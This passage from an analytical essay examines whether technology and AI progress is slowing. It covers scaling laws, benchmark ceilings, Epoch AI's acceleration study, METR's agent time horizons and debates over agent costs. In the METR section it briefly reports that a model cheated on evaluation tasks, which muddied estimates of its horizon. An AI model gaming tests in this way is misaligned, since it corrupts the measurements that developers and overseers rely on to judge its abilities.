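| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05 to $0.42 |

The forecast for 2023 held up well. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the typical solar module that year at $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. But a price of $0.62 would also have been within the forecast's range, and would have meant that the decline in cost had slowed by almost three-quarters. A forecaster in 2013 could not have ruled out a severe slowdown over ten years, even for one of the steadiest trends on record.

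Technologies that improve quickly are harder to predict. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the size of the random yearly steps rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. DNA sequencing improved the fastest of the 53 technologies and had the largest random steps.

Farmer and Lafond found no clear bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, technologies improved slightly more slowly than their past trends implied, although few of the records were long enough for a reliable test. The typical technology in this sample therefore slowed only slightly, if at all, and their method could not have predicted such a slowdown.

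Farmer and Lafond's sample leaves out many stalls. They started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and US corn. This suited their goal of forecasting technologies that were getting cheaper, but it removed two of the cases where costs are known to have risen. Whether a technology appears to stall also depends on the measure, since corn's yield per acre grew steadily while its price showed no clear trend.

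### Whether anyone can see a slowdown coming

Many forecasters look for the start of an S-curve, in which growth accelerates, reaches a turning point and then slows as it approaches a ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues explain why this rarely works. In the most common S-curve, a technology at level y with a ceiling L grows at the rate

k × (1 − y/L)

where k is its rate at the very beginning. At a tenth of its ceiling, a technology that started out growing 30% a year is still growing 27% a year, and ordinary noise easily hides the difference. About seven years later it reaches half its ceiling and its growth rate has halved. Other curves give no warning at all. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family that grows at a perfectly constant rate until halfway to the ceiling and then bends, so that even flawless early data are consistent with any ceiling that is still far enough away.

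Fitted S-curves also tend to place the turning point close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted a curve to the case numbers at successive dates. Until the real turning point arrived, each new fit put it near the date of the forecast. A forecaster who relies on such curves will therefore keep predicting an imminent slowdown until one happens. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) notes that a fit becomes trustworthy only when most of the development has already happened.

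A recent pause is weak evidence too, because progress often comes in bursts. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogs. They counted an advance as substantial when the best products improved by at least 26% between observations. Among 29 capabilities they studied closely, about 78% of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year, and on average the first year supplied 79% of the improvement over three years. A capability in this sample could go a year or two without improving and then improve sharply.

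M'Hamdi and Jeong also looked for early signs of the next jump. Across 204 capabilities, they compared forecasts based only on the past record of the best products with forecasts that added 20 other indicators, such as competition between manufacturers and the mix of products on sale. The extra indicators did not improve the forecasts. They had no data on prices or research spending, so the result does not rule out that cost could help. The result does show that plausible indicators can fail when tested on data they were not chosen to fit.

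Breaking a cost into its parts has worked better. Baumgärtner and Farmer did this for solar and wind power, with data from more than 60 countries. Solar panels and the rest of the solar system, including installation and permits, have each become about 12% cheaper per year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper per year, but the rest of the wind system has not become cheaper in almost three decades.

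The fall in total cost is then nearly certain to slow. Suppose a wind farm spends $1,000 per kilowatt on turbines and $1,000 on everything else, and only the turbines get cheaper. Its total cost at first falls 2% a year. After 17 years the turbines cost half as much, the total is $1,500 and the yearly fall is 1.3%. After another 17 years the yearly fall is 0.8%. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and to level off at about $35, while the cost of solar power keeps falling to about $8.

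Even the solar forecast depends on growing inputs. If deployment kept growing at its present pace, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so that growth has to slow before then. Under plausible assumptions about deployment, Wright's law implies that solar power will cost $12 to $15 in 2050, somewhat more than the $8 implied by extending the trend.

### What separated the stalls from the false alarms

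In the fields that stalled, buyers no longer wanted further improvements, or at least no longer wanted to pay for them. Airlines preferred cheap flights to fast ones, doctors saved new antibiotics for emergencies, and utilities needed fewer power plants. In the fields that did not stall, demand for better chips, higher crop yields and oil kept growing, and health systems kept paying for new drugs. Rising costs are easier to sustain when each advance is worth more to customers than the last.

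The number of funders also mattered. A few governments paid for Concorde, Boeing's supersonic airliner and the largest colliders, and a single vote in Congress could end a project. Hundreds of companies paid for chips, drugs and oil wells, so no single decision could stop development, and when some companies ran short of money, others could continue.

Several of the stalls also involved a single physical quantity, such as speed, clock rate or beam energy. Each faces a known constraint that engineers could describe long before the trend ended. Fields with several ways to improve were more resilient. Chip designers turned to parallel computing, and oil companies turned to a different kind of rock. Whether a technology appears to have stalled therefore depends partly on how broad the measure is. Someone tracking total computing power would have seen no stall in 2004, when clock rates levelled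 off.

None of this is a tested rule. Anyone who already knows how ten cases turned out can always find features that separate them, and several of these features occur together, since weak demand usually makes funding scarce. Chip density also met physical limits, but engineers worked around them for decades. Processor clock speed is the clearest exception to any explanation based on money alone. Chip companies kept increasing their research budgets after 2004 and customers would have bought faster processors, yet clock speed stalled. The extra spending was worthwhile only because designers had something else to improve.

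## What AI benchmarks show about the return on compute

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and found that a model's error falls as a power of the compute used to train it. Each further cut in error of the same percentage therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor, which raises developers' costs.

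### How scaling laws work

The error in these laws is called the loss. A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it 20% would have a loss of 1.6. The loss can't reach zero because text isn't perfectly predictable.

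Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes the law as

loss = E + K × C^(−κ)

where C is training compute, E is the floor that no amount of compute can lower, K is a constant and κ (kappa) sets how strongly compute helps. Only the excess loss, the part above the floor, responds to compute. Lu uses a κ of 0.063, so ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.063), or about 86%, of the excess loss. Cutting the excess by 10% takes (1/0.9)^(1/0.063), or 5.3 times, as much compute.

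The table assumes that a training run costs $1 million and that the price of compute is fixed. The middle column uses Lu's exponent, and the right-hand column uses an exponent of 0.154, which follows from the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022).

| Excess loss (first run = 1) | Cost of the run if κ is 0.063 | Cost of the run if κ is 0.154 |
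|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 0.90 | $5.3 million | $2.0 million |
| 0.81 | $28 million | $3.9 million |
| 0.73 | $151 million | $7.8 million |
| 0.66 | $804 million | $15 million |

The exponent greatly affects how much compute a 10% cut takes, but with either exponent, each cut takes a constant multiple of the compute the last one took. Developers have met that need by multiplying their compute too. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, and with Lu's exponent, they can achieve a 10% cut about once a year.

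Loss does not measure what a model can do, and a small drop in loss may bring a large change in ability or hardly any. Diminishing returns in loss were public knowledge before GPT-3, ChatGPT and the first reasoning models. Anyone who took the formula in 2020 as a sign of an imminent slowdown was wrong, since none has come in almost seven years.

Lu is concerned about what happens if budgets stop growing. The C in the formula stands for the computation a model's training requires, and engineers can do the same computation with less money and electricity by using better chips, lower-precision arithmetic or more efficient software. If a developer spends the same amount every year to keep training one model, the excess loss falls 11% in five years with no gain in efficiency. It falls 18% if efficiency doubles every 16 months, the rate one study found for image recognition between 2012 and 2019,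 and 40% if compute instead grows fivefold every year. On these assumptions, even with the efficiency gains, a developer with a frozen budget would get less than half the improvement that fivefold growth would bring.

### Two papers that found diminishing returns

Two papers from the end of 2025 used test scores instead of loss as evidence. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, plotted training compute against accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question and subjects from law to physics. The curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 computing operations and flattens out near 95%. At the 90% mark, ten times more compute would add about 12 points. At ten times that level, another tenfold increase would add about three, and further on less than one. Shukla puts the return on frontier models at one or two points per tenfold increase and concludes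 that scale alone will not produce artificial general intelligence.

This result depends more on the choice of curve than on the data. Shukla rejected simpler curves that showed no scaling pattern, then fitted an S-shaped curve through two models, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Anthropic's Claude 4.1. An S-shaped curve always flattens eventually. Shukla took agreement with several other families of curve as a sign of robustness, but the ones named are also S-shaped, so they would have flattened whatever the data. Anthropic does not publish its models' training compute, so the figure for Claude 4.1 is an estimate.

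Shukla also takes 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues as the exponent for compute, but in their formula for loss, 0.34 is the exponent for model size and 0.28 is the exponent for the amount of training data. Combining the two using Lu's method gives the 0.154 used in the table above, less than half of Shukla's figure.

Shukla's claim concerns only larger training runs and is not a prediction of stagnation. Shukla describes flattening curves as a familiar stage, after which engineers find something else to improve, and expects further gains from letting models think for longer and from better training after the initial phase.

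*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares spending with results more directly. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, the older and easier version of the same test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025. Spending per point gained therefore rose about 21-fold, from about $3 billion to $69 billion. These rising costs are relevant to El Louadi's argument against the idea that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive pace. The figures can also seem to show that progress is running out.

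The spending figures are unreliable. They come from PitchBook and CB Insights, which mainly track investment in private companies, so they probably show how much money AI firms raised rather than how much they spent on research. The 2025 figure was also a projection. The MMLU data have a larger problem, which Shukla's curve shares.

### Why a test with a ceiling always seems to slow

Nobody can score more than 100% on a test. As models approach that limit, their yearly gains shrink even if their abilities are improving as fast as ever. Epoch AI uses a formula that shows how this happens:

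score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply scores respond to capability. The table follows two imaginary developers on a test with an α of 0.1. Both start with a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty, so it scores 50%. One adds 10 points of capability every year. The other speeds up, adding 10, 12, 14 and then 16.

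| Year | Steady developer's score | Gain | Accelerating developer's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | | 50.0% | |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 90.0% | 16.9 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 97.3% | 7.3 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 99.5% | 2.1 |

Judged by their test scores, both developers seem to be stalling, and in the last year the one that is speeding up gains fewer points than the steady one. If the steady developer's spending tripled each year, its cost per unit of capability would rise 27-fold between the first year and the fourth, and its cost per point on the test would rise more than 200-fold.

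The same happens with real tests. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on a set of practice problems for a hard American mathematics contest. Anyone following only the arithmetic test could have seen almost no further progress. By August 2025, GPT-5 had reached 91% on the contest problems. According to Epoch AI, most benchmarks saturate within one to three years.

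El Louadi's figures look different as shares of the remaining errors. The 16.1-point gain matches the step from GPT-3, which scored 43.9% on MMLU, to DeepMind's Gopher, which scored 60% at the end of 2021 and so removed about 29% of the wrong answers. If the best score at the start of 2025 was around 90%, the 3.6-point gain removed more than a third of the wrong answers that were left. The last few points may be out of reach, since Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, some of them in the answer key.

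When scores are close to a benchmark's maximum, they cannot show whether progress has slowed or kept up. Measuring the pace requires a scale with no upper limit.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from how different models score on it, then gives each model the capability score that best explains all of its results. Once models reach the top scores on easier benchmarks, harder ones distinguish between them. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but in principle a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months, which matches the recent pace that Wiblin cited.

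The index is imperfect because developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks. Some of the scores it uses also come from developers' announcements, though Epoch AI runs its own tests too. Epoch AI refits the index's statistical model when new results arrive, so the scores of older AI models shift slightly.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI checked whether progress on scales of this kind had sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures:

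- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate
- an index combining several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Others bent upward gently or steeply, and the fastest would have reached infinity at a fixed date. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and the models before them.

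A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data closely, so the researchers judged each curve by its forecasts. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its error over the following six months, then moved the date forward by one model and repeated the process. They also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or only the numbered releases of the three largest developers. Their broad conclusions held in all four.

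Three of the four measures had accelerated. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the older kind. The two-line curve forecast best across the measures, but several upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so the study establishes that progress accelerated but not the shape of the acceleration.

A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML V2. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained for that setting. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

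The three measures that show acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. This makes those subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and developers have concentrated on them. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to grade. The measures also overlap, since the ECI and the mathematics index share some benchmarks. Agreement among the three measures is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were separate.

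Even so, the study is much better evidence about the pace of progress than either of the 2025 papers. It compared a constant rate of progress with faster ones on data not used to fit the curves. If progress had not sped up, the single straight line should have given the best forecasts, as it did for WeirdML V2.

With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI's updated analysis found that ECI scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models between March 2023 and February 2025. Epoch AI's earlier estimate dated the acceleration to April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The yearly gain roughly doubled in both estimates. Part of the increase came from using more compute for each answer, which training figures leave out.

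### What each point cost

Spending grew much faster than the yearly gain. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That quarterly rate is close to $40 billion a year, about 92 times the 2023 figure.

Anthropic's 2023 budget works out to $54 million per point at the old pace of 8 points a year, and its 2026 budget to about $2.7 billion per point at 15 points a year. Spending per point rose about 50-fold in three years, while progress became almost twice as fast. If rising cost per gain means a slowdown is coming, an increase that large should have been a strong sign of one.

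The calculation is rough, most obviously because it divides Anthropic's spending by the whole industry's progress. Of the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI built ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. Epoch AI judges that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025. Two variations help show how much this matters. One replaces the industry record with Anthropic's own best models, which gained about 11 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 19 a year from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5. The other uses OpenAI's spending, which Epoch AI says triples each year, and assumes this rate has held since 2023.

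| Whose spending | Growth in spending, 2023 to late 2026 | Points a year, before and after | Rise in spending per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 92-fold | 8 and 15 (industry record) | 49-fold |
| Anthropic | 92-fold | 6 and 14 (industry record, later estimate) | 40-fold |
| Anthropic | 92-fold | 11 and 19 (its own models) | 55-fold |
| OpenAI | about 30-fold | 8 and 15 (industry record) | 16-fold |

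According to Epoch AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount.

These budgets also pay for answering customers' questions, which does not raise the ECI. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so a growing share of its compute must serve users. If all of its 2023 spending but only a third of its 2026 spending went into research and training, the cost per point would have risen about 16-fold instead of 49-fold.

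Some of the rise also reflects the price of compute. Anthropic told investors that capacity it rents at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Short-term deals made up about $5 billion of the quarter's $9.9 billion bill, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing. If short-term capacity cost twice as much, Anthropic could have had the same compute for about $7.4 billion under long contracts. That would lower the cost per point by a quarter, which is small compared with the 50-fold rise.

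Epoch AI also changed its ECI method in November 2026. The gains in the table all use the older method, so they aren't comparable with newer scores. Cost per point rises about 15-fold to 55-fold depending on the assumptions, and no reasonable set of assumptions gives a falling cost per point or slowing progress.

### The walls of 2024 and 2025

People have twice announced, with good sources, that AI progress was stalling. In November 2024, The Information reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The scaling laws describe pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text.

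The reports were largely right about that phase. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.6 on the ECI, a record for a model without reasoning but five points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier. People who inferred that AI as a whole was stalling were wrong, because the record score rose from 136.6 when The Information published its story to 150.3 a year later. Developers had moved to a different way of using compute, much as chip designers moved to parallel processing when clock speeds stalled.

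The second round followed the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Many users found it disappointing after two years of anticipation, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker*, "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's scale was almost exactly on the trend for reasoning models. The record rose only 0.3 points over the next three months, which must have looked like confirmation of a slowdown. It then rose nearly five points between early October and mid-December, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised it to 162.5.

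The ARC-AGI tests are a second source of evidence for the same period. François Chollet, then at Google, designed the original in 2019 with puzzles that are easy for people but hard for systems that rely on memorized patterns. Language models did very badly on it for years, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, weeks after the reports that AI progress was hitting a wall, the ARC Prize organization announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 76%, and 88% with far more compute. Chollet and colleagues published a harder version, *ARC-AGI-2*, in May 2025, and the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of interactive environments, in March 2026.

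| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5%, GPT-4o, 2024 | 76%, o3, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, o3, May 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1%, best models, March 2026 | 70.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 79%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |

The November 2026 scores come from two articles by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. People could solve every environment in that test when it came out.

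These jumps exaggerate progress for the same reason that MMLU understates it. Test scores rise fastest with capability in the middle of the range, so a model there gains many points from a modest improvement. Developers also worked on these tests knowing they were prestigious. But each version was designed to be hard for the methods of its day, and the best models went from almost no points to most of those available in about eighteen months on ARC-AGI-2 and eight on ARC-AGI-3.

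People who said in 2024 and 2025 that AI had hit a wall were reacting to real lulls, and the ECI shows others. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the record score rose by only 0.3 points, even though training budgets were growing quickly. The record rose again soon after, and progress then accelerated.

The latest lull in Epoch AI's published scores came in the summer of 2026. The record rose by less than one point between late April and mid-August, while the trend implied a rise of about four. The best model's score in mid-August, 162.5, was two points below the trend line but within Epoch AI's 90% range for that date, 161.2 to 169.9. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after those scores were collected.

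## What it costs to run AI agents on longer tasks

Part of the recent acceleration came from letting models use more compute per answer, and whoever runs the model pays for that compute. If agents can complete longer tasks only at an ever higher cost per task, their measured time horizons could keep doubling while fewer customers find the work worth buying.

Suppose an agent can finish a one-hour task for $30. As better models arrive, agents finish a two-hour task for $120, a four-hour task for $480 and an eight-hour task for $1,920. An engineer who earns $120 an hour would cost $120, $240, $480 and $960 for the same tasks. The time horizon has doubled three times without slowing, but the agent has gone from costing a quarter as much as the engineer to costing twice as much.

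### How METR estimates time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to finish each task as fast as they can, and averages their successful times. Each agent then attempts every task six times. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR fits a curve that links an agent's chance of success to the human time T:

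chance of success = 1 / (1 + (T / H)^k)

H is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when T equals H. The constant k sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The 80% horizon is H / 4^(1/k), which is a quarter of H if k is 1 and about a tenth of H if k is 0.6.

Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the following values from METR's data file as of October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

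| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes |
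| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

For models released since 2023, the doubling time in that file is 129 days (range 104 to 158). It depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for old models dropped and those for new ones rose.

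By the spring of 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above that length unreliable. Cheating also made the models' time horizons harder to estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counts its cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR did not endorse any of these estimates.

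*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, gives a new estimate based on longer tasks, including some that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the tasks in METR's new set are estimates.

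The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons 2.3-fold in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also isn't equally hard at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. These errors carry over to any estimate of cost per hour that divides by a horizon.

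### Ord's estimate of the hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that hardly anyone was asking what METR's results cost to produce. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task as long as its 50% horizon, divided by that length. If an agent has a two-hour horizon and attempting a two-hour task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10.

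Ord could not get the figure from METR's total spending. METR tests for the best a model can do, so it lets agents keep working well past the point where extra compute helps, and the amount of waste differs from model to model. Ord instead used a chart METR published with its GPT-5 evaluation, which plots the time horizon each model reaches against the amount it may spend per task. The chart also shows human engineers, at about $120 an hour.

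Each model's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Ord marked two points on it. At the "sweet spot", the ratio of spending to horizon is at its lowest, and a 10% bigger budget lengthens the horizon by 10%. Beyond that point, each extra dollar adds less. At the "saturation point", a 10% bigger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that the saturation threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it is closer to what METR's headline figures measure.

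At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. They cost far more near the top of their range, where Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour and o3 to $350. The o3 figure is for its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it fails half the time, and is almost three times the engineer's rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. That is about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much.

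Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that unsustainable growth in the compute used to run models is partly driving METR's trend. If so, the gap between what agents can do in principle and what is worth paying for will keep widening. He compares the best results to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical.

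Ord acknowledged that the chart covers few models and that he did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate the strength of the correlation. Most of the high figures are for OpenAI's models, and he suspected that the prices used for them were too high, since METR had estimated those prices from that of o1, an unusually expensive model.

### The reply from METR's task data

In 2026, a critic of Ord's analysis used METR's published records of individual runs to compare the costs of agents and people. For each run, the critic multiplied the number of tokens by the model's average price per token, then divided by what a person would have cost on the same task. A ratio of 1 means the agent and the person cost the same.

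For each model, the critic found the median ratio among completed tasks close in length to the model's 50% horizon. This median was roughly 3% for current frontier models, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among completed tasks, the ratio fell with task length, but probably because agents complete only the cheaper long tasks.

The critic then capped spending and measured the "affordable" horizon, the longest task on which an agent has at least a 50% chance of both succeeding and staying under the cap. For models released since 2024, this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap was 1/4 of the human cost, 1/32 of it, or absent. If higher spending had been driving the trend, progress under the tightest cap should have been clearly slower.

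The two analyses differ so sharply because they divide different costs by the same horizon. Ord uses the budget available for every task, which must cover the most expensive task that helps raise the horizon. For example, an agent with a $12 limit might complete several eight-hour tasks for $12 each, or $1.50 per human hour. If those successes raise its fitted 50% horizon to two hours, Ord's method divides $12 by two and gives $6 an hour, although no task cost more than $1.50 an hour. In METR's data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, while Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon of that length. The critic estimates that the method overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model, and an error that varies this much could create or hide a trend.

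The reply is better evidence on whether rising spending produced the trend, because it uses what each run consumed rather than points read off a chart, covers more and newer models, and tests the claim directly by capping the cost. Its 3% ratio is less certain. It leaves out most of the cost of failed runs, although the critic found no upward trend when they were included. The critic also assumed equal amounts of input and output tokens, which have different prices, because the records do not separate them. METR thinks its human times are too long, because the people it pays lack the background knowledge of someone already on the project. If that person would take half as long, the ratio would be 6%. None of these problems comes close to a thirtyfold error.

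### When an agent is worth its price

Using an agent costs more than running it, because someone has to check its work and redo the failures. Suppose a two-hour task costs $240 when an engineer does it. If an agent tries first, an engineer spends 15 minutes checking the result, which costs $30, and half the time has to do the whole task anyway, which adds $120 on average. The agent then saves money only if its attempt costs less than $90, or $45 for each hour the task would take the engineer. At Ord's figure for GPT-5, the attempt costs $240 and the total is $390, about 60% more than the engineer alone. At the other analysis's figure of 3% of the human cost, the attempt costs $7 and the total is $157, about a third less than the engineer alone.

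Retrying is a cheap way to raise an agent's success rate, but it helps only with tasks the agent completes on some attempts and not others. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

Work outside the benchmark is also harder for agents. METR found that they do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Faisal reports that the author Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of real workplace tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. He estimated about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A customer with similar workplace tasks would pay for much more checking than the example assumes and would find fewer tasks worth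 giving to agents, however little the tokens cost.

### The cost of training agents for longer tasks

Ord has made a related argument about training. He argues that reinforcement learning scales worse than pre-training, so the same gain in capability takes a larger multiple of compute. One reason is that a model gets a signal from every token it predicts in pre-training, but may get only one grade for a long task in reinforcement learning.

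This mattered little while reinforcement learning was a small part of the budget. Suppose a developer spends $99 million on pre-training and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Spending 100 times as much on reinforcement learning only about doubles the total, from $100 million to $199 million. Another tenfold increase raises the total to about $1.1 billion, more than five times as much. A poor return on compute is therefore easier to afford during the first increase than the second, and progress during the first will look faster than the developer can sustain.

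If Ord is right, the speed-up that Epoch AI found, mostly in programming and mathematics, is partly a one-off. It would fade as reinforcement learning came to dominate training budgets, even if those budgets kept growing at their usual rate. The 3.6-month doubling time in November 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown yet. METR's data also don't show that reinforcement learning always makes a model better value. Ord notes that o1 did better with small token budgets than o3 and GPT-5, which had more of this training.

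### How quickly the price of a capability falls

Even if the best agents are too expensive when they can first complete tasks of a new length, their price may soon fall. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of models with equal scores falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $240 at first would cost $24 to $48 a year later. Epoch AI's FrontierMath example works out to a fall of about fivefold a year.

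The same data give Ord some support, because the cost of running frontier models rose over that period. But part of the rise came from a one-time switch to reasoning models.

Prices may have fallen more slowly in 2026. Chip rents would double in a year if the rise Wiblin described continued. If providers passed the full increase on to customers, a five- to tenfold yearly fall in prices would shrink to a 2.5- to fivefold fall.

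These rates give a way to estimate how much damage rising hourly costs could do. Suppose Ord is right and the hourly cost at the frontier triples every year, while buyers refuse to pay more than a fixed amount per hour. Each new capability then has to wait until its price falls far enough, and every year the wait gets longer by

ln 3 / ln p

years, where p is the factor by which the price of a given capability falls each year. The table shows the result if the best horizon doubles every four months.

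| Yearly fall in the price of a capability | Growth in the wait, per year | Doubling time of the affordable horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 6 months | 5.9 months |
| Fivefold | 8 months | 6.7 months |
| 2.5-fold | 14 months | 8.8 months |

On these assumptions, customers would see a real slowdown that wouldn't appear on METR's chart. At the lowest rate of price decline, their progress would be less than half as fast as the frontier's, though still exponential, with the affordable horizon more than doubling every year. The assumed tripling was chosen to favor Ord's case, since the run-by-run data show no rise in hourly cost relative to a person's.

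At a constant 3% of an engineer's pay, a two-hour task costs about $7 to run and a 40-hour task about $144. The longer task is worth twenty times as much to the customer, so the price is no harder to justify, but running it takes about twenty times as much computing at the same price per unit of compute. As agents take on longer work, their total computing needs can therefore grow very quickly even while each hour of work they replace stays cheap.

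## How long AI spending can keep growing

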